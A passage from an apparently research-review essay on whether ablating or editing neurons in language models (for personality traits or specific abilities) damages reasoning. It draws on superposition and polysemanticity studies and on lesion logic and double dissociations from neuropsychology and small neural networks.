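The domains remain separate with all three methods. Zeroing the top language neurons lowers scores in the other domains by only 0.7 points, so the small effect was not just a result of the swap. This result also contrasts with AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that models couldn't do anything verbal without their language units. Comparing sentences with non-words picks out units that respond to meaningful text in general, whereas Han and colleagues' pairs pick out neurons that help choose a particular word or word ending.

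But zeroing lowers performance within each domain by less than half as much as swapping does. A swapped-in activation pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer, while zeroing only removes the neuron's contribution. Zeroing the top formal-reasoning neurons lowered the model's score on other formal tasks by just 6 points, so most of its ability on those tasks must either depend on neurons outside the top 0.1% or survive because other neurons compensate.

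Han and colleagues also give one example of free text. They zeroed 5% of the neurons and asked the model how heat changes a rubber band. Zeroing the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact. We would expect this if language and reasoning used separate neurons, though the example is a single question.

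### Does the pattern come from the prompts?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, which could make them activate the same neurons whether or not the model is reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. Its reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from random guessing because it usually gave the same answer to both versions.

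In GPT-2, overlap was 2.7 times as large within domains as between them, compared with about 4.4 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. The prompts were the same for all the models, so their wording alone can't produce the full pattern. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. But GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, so the comparison doesn't establish that this ability is the cause.

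They also measured how similar the prompts were in meaning. Grouping the tasks by this similarity reproduced the four domains much less well than grouping them by shared neurons. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after they accounted for similarity, but the effect was only about a third as large with their best measure of sentence meaning as with simpler measures. Similar wording may therefore explain a good part of the pattern. Seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks also share one prompt format, which could increase their overlap.

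### Larger edits reach shared neurons

The separation weakens as the lists get longer. The overlaps below are averages over six models. The losses come from swapping activations in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with each domain weighted equally.

| Share of neurons listed | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Loss, same domain | Loss, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
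| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found so little difference in overlap. Their circuits had to preserve 85% of a task's performance, which in their finer-grained analysis required far more than 0.1% of the model. Circuits that large would include many units that most tasks share. Their models were also much smaller, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

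The number of neurons selected matters for trait editing too. NPTI changes nearly 5% of Llama's neurons for each trait, while DPN-LE changes about 0.3%. If traits behave like these abilities, an edit as large as NPTI's would change many neurons that reasoning also uses, even if reasoning didn't use the neurons most important for the trait. This is consistent with NPTI's larger losses on GSM8K, though DPN-LE's weaker edits also explain much of the difference.

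### Where would a trait fall?

The 46 tasks test whether a model can choose a correct answer, usually a word, a number or a short phrase, and the attribution scores come from the last token of the prompt. A trait shows in how a model responds across many situations and often over a whole reply, so none of these tasks measures one.

Of the four domains, social reasoning seems closest to traits such as agreeableness, extraversion and neuroticism. But recognising a feeling is different from tending to show it. A curt model can still work out that a student feels ashamed when a classmate humiliates them in front of the class. The neurons for recognising emotions might therefore have little to do with how warm or anxious the model's own replies are. Hallucination is even harder to match to a domain, because none of the four tests factual recall.

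Swapping the social-reasoning neurons' activations lowered scores in the other domains by only 2.0 points on average, and zeroing those neurons in Qwen lowered them by 0.6. These losses are far smaller than the GSM8K losses from lowering extraversion. Even if extraversion does depend on the social-reasoning neurons, this seems to be evidence against Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that shared neurons caused the GSM8K losses.

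However, a small loss on short answers could become a large one on GSM8K, where errors build up over many steps. The average loss could also be small even if particular tasks were seriously damaged. The study has 1,490 combinations in which the neurons come from one domain and the task from another. If 93 of these had each lost 40 points and the rest had lost nothing, the average loss would still be 2.5 points. A trait edit could likewise seriously damage one kind of reasoning while sparing most others.

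Researchers could use Han and colleagues' method to test traits directly by writing pairs of prompts that call for different dispositions. One prompt might lead the model to accept a request for a favour, and a nearly identical one might lead it to decline. Researchers could then compare the top neurons for that choice with those for the four domains, and switch off the neurons for the choice while the model solves GSM8K problems.

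## Does a single neuron do one job or several?

Switching off a neuron removes everything it does, so if it contributes both to agreeable replies and to carrying digits in addition, the model loses both contributions. Separate lists of top neurons, like those Han and colleagues found for language and reasoning, don't rule out this kind of overlap, because a neuron in the top 0.1% for one task may still make a smaller contribution to another.

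A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example, in an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In late 2026, several researchers challenged the widely held view that most neurons in language models are polysemantic.

### Storing more features than there are neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and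 at 90% it stored all five.

Three features can share two neurons, P and Q, if their directions are spaced like the points of a triangle:

- The user is upset: (1, 0)
- The sum needs a carry: (−0.5, 0.87)
- The text is French: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations of P and Q by that feature's two numbers, adds the results, and treats a negative total as zero. If only the carry feature is present, the result is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for that feature and zero for the other two. If the user is upset and the sum needs a carry, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the result for each of these two features is only 0.5. This effect is called interference, and it does little harm to the network's performance if the features rarely occur together.

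The table shows what a later layer reads when one feature is present and a researcher has silenced one neuron.

| Feature present | Neither silenced | P silenced | Q silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset user | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25, and French also reads 0.25 |
| French | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25, and carry also reads 0.25 |

Silencing either neuron affects more than one feature. Silencing P completely removes the upset-user feature but also weakens the other two by a quarter. Silencing Q leaves the upset-user feature unchanged but makes the carry and French features indistinguishable.

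With more neurons, the overlaps can be much smaller, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But each feature may then be spread over many neurons, and each neuron may serve many features. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in their toy networks, but warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real ones.

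Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Across two neurons, two features might have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. But silencing either neuron halves the signal for both features, and silencing the second also makes them impossible to tell apart. Evidence against superposition is not enough to show that switching off single neurons is safe.

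### The case for single-purpose neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Some of it came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model in which a feature for cars seemed to be hidden among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and that the network therefore wasn't storing anything there.

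Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model, were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons that covered broader categories, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger model had a neuron for each kind. If language models behave the same way, switching off a neuron in a small model would remove a wider range of related things than in a large one.

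Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that start with one use and then take on neighbouring ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses might think they were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

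A neuron's activation has two poles, positive and negative, and each pole can do a single job unrelated to the other's. Zeroing the neuron would remove both jobs, but an edit could avoid this by limiting only the positive or only the negative activations. Even a small share of mixed neurons adds up in a large edit. NPTI changes about 20,000 neurons, so if 3% of them were mixed, that would be 600.

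Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from the older view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They assume that each neuron contributes to several features and that its contribution depends on the context.

### Deleting the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues tested the idea on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. On every token, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

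The weak activations belong to different neurons on different tokens, so this result doesn't mean we could permanently delete 92% of the neurons. It does suggest that a typical neuron matters on few tokens. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range across texts. Zeroing such a neuron would change little on most tokens. NPTI's personality edits instead raise the gates of thousands of neurons on every token, including the many tokens where the model would normally hardly use those neurons.

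The researchers also traced what activates each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were "genuinely polysemantic". Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

A 2.9% rise in average loss could still mean serious damage to reasoning. If the average loss is 2, it rises by an average of 0.058 per token. If the whole increase came from one token in 50, the loss on those tokens would rise by 2.9, enough to cut the probability of a correct digit from 95% to about 5%.

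Tigges and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. They title one part of their results "Restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which suggests that deleting the weak activations harmed reasoning and that putting some of them back repaired at least part of the damage.

The name presumably refers to the two factors that a gated MLP multiplies to get an activation. Each can be positive or negative, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four sign combinations sometimes have different functions. In this Qwen model, the gate first passes through SiLU, a function that barely changes large positive values but turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. With a gate of 3 and a second factor of 2, the activation is 5.7. With a gate of −1 and a second factor of −2, it is only 0.54. A rule that keeps the strongest activations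 would therefore delete most double negatives, regardless of their role in reasoning.

Other work supports the idea that small negative values can matter and that their effects may not show up in the loss. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied a rare kind of neuron that helps a model tell similar inputs apart. When they zeroed only the negative inputs to the activation function in a few of these neurons, the model became much worse at grammar. They then did the same to a much larger number of ordinary neurons, enough to match the effect on perplexity. This left grammar largely intact but did more harm on other tests. Two edits with the same effect on perplexity can therefore damage different abilities.

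### More neurons in larger models

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose in the other three families that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

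The Qwen model looks less sparse in this analysis as well. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the model's shared expert, which runs on every token. With that expert included, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

These counts don't show how many jobs a neuron has, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token with each doing one narrow job. But they do matter for editing. If a model keeps 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens. Some neurons may be kept on almost every token and others on very few, but a set picked for a trait would have to be used unusually rarely to play no part in a mathematics solution of several hundred tokens.

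The number of jobs a neuron appears to have also depends on the text researchers examine. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, calls for tests on unusual material, such as gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. If a neuron does a second job only on such text, a study of ordinary prose would miss it. Studies of trait editing would benefit most from adding long worked solutions to mathematics problems.

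### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Superposition predicts something similar, so this result is not strong evidence against it.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one of two features is present and the network must determine which, from simultaneous interference, where both are present. Toy networks tolerate a lot of alternating interference but avoid the simultaneous kind, so they tend to combine features that seldom occur together. If two independent features each appear on 1% of tokens, exactly one appears on about 2% of tokens, and both appear on 0.01%. A neuron that represented both features would almost never represent them on the same token, but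 zeroing it would still remove both.

A neuron that never does two jobs at once can still have more than one job, as Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron shows. It has one job if we count only what it adds, which is "John" each time. But the model uses it for at least two different Johns, the password cracker and the Gospel author, and an edit affects both. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John", so someone relying on that description might not expect this. Checking the output vector as well would help.

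The same could happen with a trait. For example, a neuron that pushes the model towards words of doubt, such as "wait" or "not sure", might make replies to personal questions sound anxious and also prompt the model to check its work in a mathematics solution. Although the neuron pushes towards the same words in both cases, silencing it to reduce neuroticism could leave more errors uncorrected.

Larger edits make such side effects more likely. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get just one fact wrong, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Suppose removing a trait means silencing 150 neurons, each with an independent 1% chance of mattering to some kind of reasoning. The probability that at least one matters is then 78%.

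### Choosing neurons by word sense

Looking for neurons that respond to the target but not to related concepts can make an edit cleaner. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tried this with words that have two meanings, such as "bank". A neuron that is active for both the lender and the riverside looks polysemantic, but it may only be responding to the word itself.

In a comparison of nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar MLP activations than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words. Some apparent polysemanticity therefore comes from shared spelling, which is consistent with Cammarata's argument that uses that look unrelated often have something in common.

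Ait Hou and Hwa then used Cohen's $d$ to measure how differently each neuron responded to a word's two senses. They called a neuron sense-selective if $d$ was above 2, and sense-blind if $d$ was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective. In GPT-2, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages and measured how much perplexity changed on sentences that used each sense. They averaged the results over 53 words.

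| Change in perplexity | Sense-A neurons ablated | Sense-B neurons ablated | Sense-blind neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sense-A sentences | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| On sense-B sentences | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Gap between the two | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Ablating sense-selective neurons mostly affected the intended meaning. The evidence is much stronger for sense B than for sense A. For sense A, ablating these neurons caused an increase of 0.55, which is smaller than the change of 0.64 in the other direction caused by ablating random neurons.

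The advantage of targeting sense-selective neurons also seems to shrink in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output probabilities 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the same number of sense-blind or random ones. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

Restricting a ROME edit to sense-selective neurons made it slightly better at changing one sense while leaving the other alone. It scored 0.540 on a measure of this ability, compared with 0.519 for ordinary ROME and 0.512 for an edit restricted to sense-blind neurons. The improvement over ordinary ROME was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

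DPN-LE uses the same statistic to pick personality neurons, but with a much lower threshold of 0.8, and it compares high-trait prompts only with low-trait ones. A neuron can pass that test and still be strongly active during arithmetic. An equivalent of Ait Hou and Hwa's filter would also compare each neuron's activity on trait prompts with its activity on GSM8K solutions, and exclude neurons that are strongly active on both.

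## What do selective deficits after brain damage show?

Neuropsychologists draw conclusions about the mind from which abilities brain damage destroys and which it spares. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients with damage to the left frontal lobe who understood speech fairly well but could not speak, and Carl Wernicke described patients with damage to the temporal lobe who could speak but understood little. These two sets of patients are not enough to show that the brain has one system for producing speech and another for understanding it.

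### When the spared task is easier

One patient who fails at one task and succeeds at another is weak evidence for separate systems, because the second task may just be easier. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, compare this to walking and running. Many people who walk normally can hardly run, yet both use the same legs and lungs.

Neuropsychologists call such a pattern a resource artefact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that walking and running both depend on lung capacity, and that a person has a share $r$ of their normal capacity left. Running speed falls in proportion to $r$, while walking suffers only when less than half the capacity is left:

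$$\text{walking} = \min(1,\ 2r), \qquad \text{running} = r$$

| Lung capacity left | Walking speed | Running speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |

Someone with half their lung capacity walks normally but runs at half speed. Damage to one resource that walking and running share has produced a single dissociation.

In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Martin Davies (2010) cites experiments on rats that Karl Lashley described in 1930. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but destroying as much as 50% did not affect its performance in a simpler one. A rat missing 30% would have shown a single dissociation, with impaired performance in only the complex maze, but nobody would infer that it had a separate brain system for each maze.

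### Why a second patient helps

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that a second patient with the opposite pattern would be better evidence. In the lung example, losing lung capacity never impairs walking more than running, so it couldn't leave a person able to run normally but not walk. If such a person existed, lung capacity alone couldn't explain both cases.

Two patients with memory problems form a well-known double dissociation. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, H.M. could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. K.F., who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. Under the leading theory at the time, information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, which would make K.F.'s pattern impossible. His case shifted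 opinion towards the view that there is a second route into long-term memory.

Tim Shallice pointed out in 1988 that researchers have to compare patients with each other on each task, not just compare each patient's own scores. Suppose two tasks share one resource, and as it is lost, scores on task A collapse while scores on task B decline steadily. A patient with 60% of the resource left scores 95% on A and 60% on B, and a patient with 40% left scores 20% on A and 40% on B. The first patient outscores the second on both tasks, as we would expect of someone with milder damage. The results look like a double dissociation only because the first patient does better on A than on B and the second does better on B than on A.

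The stricter test is whether each of two patients outscores the other on a different task. Differences in a single resource can't produce this result if losing more of the resource never improves performance, because the patient with more of it left would do at least as well on every task.

### What else has to be true

Inferring separate systems also requires assuming that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. Damage must only subtract from these components, without adding new ones or reorganising the rest, so that a patient's performance reflects the original system with something missing. People must also share one architecture, because the evidence comes from different patients. If H.M.'s memory had been organised differently from K.F.'s before their injuries, comparing the two would be little help in understanding how either worked.

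Patients may also find a new way to do a task using parts that still work. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) shows how this could mislead. In its example, a person normally stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If their right hand is injured, they can pick fruit with the left but can't write. If their legs are injured, they can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. Both tasks normally use the hand and the legs equally, so this double dissociation arises only because the tasks have different back-up strategies.

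Even when the assumptions hold, the two systems may be almost identical. Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite problem. Each person has one digestive system for both foods. The processes differ in some small chemical step, and a fault in that step is enough to produce the dissociation. A similarly small difference could be enough to let someone remove one function and keep another, provided the intervention hits only the part that differs.

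### Logic without language

Recent research on language and logic avoids several of these problems by combining brain scans with tests of patients. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning…*, scanned 29 healthy adults. They located each person's language areas by comparing responses to sentences and non-words, the same kind of test that AlKhamissi and colleagues gave to language models. They then measured how much those areas responded to harder reasoning.

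Seventeen people worked out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], or applied a rule they had been told. They also found the odd one out in harder and easier sets of patterns. Twenty-three people judged harder and easier logical arguments. The table gives the extra activity in the language areas, as a percentage change in the scanner signal.

| Comparison | Extra activity | p-value |
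|---|---|---|
| Sentences against non-words | 1.55 | < 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule against applying one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Harder against easier arguments | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Harder against easier patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The language areas were active during the logical arguments because people had to read them, but harder deductions didn't increase this activity. Finding a rule had a small effect on it.

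Two men with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., then did the rule-finding task and a version of the pattern task. Both had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had trouble working out who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin." Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of healthy people of similar age. On the pattern test, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

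The patients alone provide only a single dissociation, but task difficulty is unlikely to explain it. If it did, the puzzles would have to be easier than understanding a short sentence, but most people find them much harder. The study included no one with the opposite pattern, impaired logic and intact language. It does cite evidence that damage to a different set of areas, the "multiple demand" network, lowers fluid intelligence. In the scans, that network responded strongly to finding rules and to harder patterns, but not to harder logical arguments, which activated other areas.

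The scans also help address the possibility that the brain reorganises after damage. S.A. was 78 when he took the tests, some 33 years after his brain damage, so other areas could have taken over reasoning by then. The healthy participants had no such damage, and their language areas also hardly responded to harder reasoning. Scans can't show whether a person needs an area to reason, but the patients' results provide evidence of that.

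Critics of this separation point out that people with aphasia who have worse language often do worse on some reasoning tests. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can damage neighbouring areas with different functions, so losing two abilities together is weaker evidence than losing one and keeping the other. Two patients is a small sample, but aphasia this severe is rare, and people with milder aphasia might still be reasoning with what remains of their language areas. The patients couldn't take the purely deductive test because it used words, so the evidence about deductive reasoning comes only from the scans.

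### A circuit that suggests the wrong parts

Nobody can check an architecture inferred for people against a wiring diagram, so Chater and Ganis tried the method on a flip-flop, a simple electronic circuit that stores one bit in a computer's memory. The circuit has two tasks. In "repetition", it copies each letter in a stream of a's and b's. In "rehearsal", it ignores new letters and keeps producing the last one it received. Chater and Ganis damaged the circuit in 30 ways, by cutting a wire or making a component faulty.

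| Result | Number of lesions |
|---|---|
| Lost repetition only | 5 |
| Lost rehearsal only | 9 |
| Lost both | 16 |

The circuit has at most two stages, one that lets the input through or blocks it and one that stores the current letter, and both tasks use both stages. A neuropsychologist who saw only these results might wrongly infer a repetition module, a rehearsal module, and a switch that chooses between them.

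The details of each fault explain how opposite deficits could arise. After some lesions, the circuit could change its output from a to b but not back, so it couldn't copy a mixed sequence, though it could still hold a letter. After other lesions, it copied correctly but produced a fixed letter when it should have held the last one.

These faults also can't be reduced to the loss of a single resource. A component with two inputs can fail in many ways, and Chater and Ganis found that equally severe faults had very different effects on the two tasks. The circuit shows that a double dissociation can suggest the wrong modules even when a system has separate components, but it is tiny, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in studies of brains.

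### Double dissociations in small neural networks

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the same problem in networks that learn. They trained a network with eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs to copy strings of eight binary digits, except that it had to flip the last three digits when the first four were all the same. For example, 11110110 became 11110001. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. They did not build separate parts into the network for the rule and the exceptions.

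| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all the weights | 0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cutting one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutting a different connection | 41.5% | 0% |

Cutting one connection mostly spared the rule, and cutting another completely spared the exceptions. But the network had only about twice as many hidden units as the task required, so losing a single unit or connection could have a large effect. Bullinaria and Chater doubted that the result would hold in larger networks.

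Bullinaria (2005) explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that, in later work, the double dissociations became single ones as networks grew, with damage harming exceptions more than the rule. To see why, he compared each connection's contribution to an output unit with the unit's total input. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total, so removing one could change the answer, but very few were larger in a network with 100 hidden units.

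In a large network, random damage shrinks all the totals by about the same proportion. Suppose an output is correct when its total is above 2.2, and the total is 10 for a string that follows the rule and 4 for an exception. Removing half the connections reduces these to about 5 and 2, so the network still gets the rule-following string right but gets the exception wrong. No amount of random damage would make it get the exception right and the rule-following string wrong. Rule-following strings have larger totals because they reinforce one another in training, whereas exceptions pull the weights in other directions.

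A large network under random damage therefore behaves much like a single shared resource. The performance curves can still cross if some exceptions appear far more often in training than some regular items, but that is the misleading pattern Shallice described. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding artifacts of small network size can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. He also acknowledges that failing to find a counterexample is less conclusive than finding one.

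### Opposite deficits from the same pathway

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) modelled a double dissociation between two patients. C.A.V. could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. In Plaut's network, one pathway made a first estimate of a word's meaning from its spelling, and a "clean-up" pathway refined it. Concrete words had more features of meaning, which helped the clean-up pathway, so abstract words depended more on the first estimate.

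Removing 20% of the connections from spelling to the hidden units mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and removing 70% of the connections from meaning to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete ones. Both pathways processed both kinds of word, so neither was a module for abstract or concrete words. Bullinaria doesn't consider this a counterexample to his conclusion, because the damage was in two places that contribute to abstract and concrete words to different degrees. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about what to call a module.

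That reply doesn't address another of Plaut's results. Random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, as Malharin and Magnuson (2023) point out in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*. Two patients could therefore have opposite deficits after damage to the same pathway, just because they lost different connections. But the network had only ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer, so this result could be an artifact of its small size, like those Bullinaria found.

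Malharin and Magnuson repeated the experiment with a simpler network that connected the sounds of 80 words directly to their meanings. Damaging between 10% and 80% of the connections from sound to meaning produced double dissociations at every level of damage. Damaging the connections among the meaning units impaired only concrete words, so even this simple network had developed some division of labour.

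### Do deficits reveal what the lost part did?

In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) checked inferences from damage against what each unit had learned. They trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task and removed one hidden unit at a time. In an average network, removing any one of about four units harmed performance on the rule more than on the exceptions, and removing any one of about five others harmed performance on the exceptions more.

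In one network examined closely, units representing a single digit mattered for the rule, and units recognising the exceptional strings mattered for the exceptions. Removing units with no recognisable role did little harm. A measure of how specialised a unit was accounted for 78% of the variation in the errors caused by removing it. Opposite deficits can therefore reflect real specialisation, even when it arose through training rather than design.

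But the deficit didn't always reveal a unit's whole role. In a network that classified logical arguments, removing one unit caused errors only on "if… then" arguments, although its activity showed that it also responded to "not both… and" arguments. The link between a unit's specialisation and the errors caused by removing it was also weaker in a network with the more common S-shaped activation function.

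The type of damage also affects which deficits appear. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) compared cutting connections, removing units, scaling down the weights, and adding noise to weights or activations. They applied all but the last to a model that learned the names and features of 48 items, including animals and tools. In an earlier study, cutting connections had impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights had impaired the naming of animals more than that of human-made objects. The earlier researchers matched each pattern to a different brain disease.

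Guest and colleagues got the same results with one set of training items. With another, similarly structured set, cutting connections impaired performance on human-made objects more than on animals. The direction of a dissociation can therefore depend on the statistics of a network's training data as well as on its architecture. In a second model, which performed everyday sequences of actions, every kind of damage except scaling down the weights had equivalent effects.

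### A matter of evidence, not proof

Davies accepts that double dissociations can arise without separate modules, but he denies that this undermines neuropsychology. Researchers were pointing out by 1968 that a double dissociation doesn't logically prove separate modules, although Teuber once called it "what is needed for conclusive proof". In Davies's view, neuropsychologists infer separate systems because these best explain the evidence, as scientists do in other fields. Artificial networks add rival explanations, which researchers then have to compare.

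Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how a double dissociation $D$ can favour a theory with two systems, $T_2$, over a theory with one, $T_1$:

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The last fraction measures how plausible the theories were beforehand, and the one before it measures how much more likely the double dissociation is with two systems than with one.

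For the one-system theory, Davies takes an estimate from a study by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow. They trained one network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 copies, regular verbs stayed at 95% or more of their original accuracy while irregular verbs fell to half or less. Only one copy showed the reverse. The chance that two copies picked at random form a double dissociation is then

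$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 0.0000013$$

or about 1.3 in a million. Davies gives no figure for a network with two routes. If it were one in 10,000, a double dissociation would multiply the odds in favour of two systems by about 75. Odds of 1 to 10 against two systems would become 7.5 to 1 in favour, but odds of 1 to 1,000 against would still be about 13 to 1 against.

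However, neuropsychologists look for striking cases, and with enough patients even a rare pattern will turn up. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network are just the two tails of a bell curve. It therefore helps to know how common each deficit is. In Plunkett and Bandelow's network, one deficit was 126 times as common as the other, whereas they would expect a more even balance if there were two routes.

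Davies agrees with Plunkett and Bandelow that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the two patients have damage in different places, as Teuber's original definition required. If the deficits were only chance variation in how damage affects one system, there would be less reason to expect each deficit to follow damage in a particular place. But different locations don't prove that the two tasks use separate systems. In Chater and Ganis's flip-flop, damage in different places produced opposite deficits even though both tasks used the whole circuit.

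## Does lesion logic hold for language models?

Neuropsychologists who draw inferences from brain damage assume that the mind has independent parts, that damage only removes parts, and that everyone shares one architecture. They can rarely check these assumptions, but researchers who ablate neurons in a language model can. In language models, the assumptions hold only partly.

The assumption of a shared architecture is the least problematic one for language models, because a researcher can damage two copies of one model, which then differ only in the damage. The assumption matters when someone applies a result to another model. Roll and colleagues damaged five models of about a billion parameters from three families, and the mix of language errors was similar across families (the average cosine similarity was about 0.94). Training a model to follow instructions reduced the number of errors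 by 81% but left their relative frequencies similar. Models differ far more in how much damage they tolerate, as LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP do. Findings about the kinds of errors that damage causes may therefore carry over between models better than findings about how much damage a model tolerates.

### Later layers can make up for the damage

An ablated model can compensate immediately, because an ablation in one layer changes what every later layer does on the same token. Researchers call this self-repair when those changes offset the loss. The model can't relearn a skill over months, as a patient with a brain lesion may, because its weights stay fixed.

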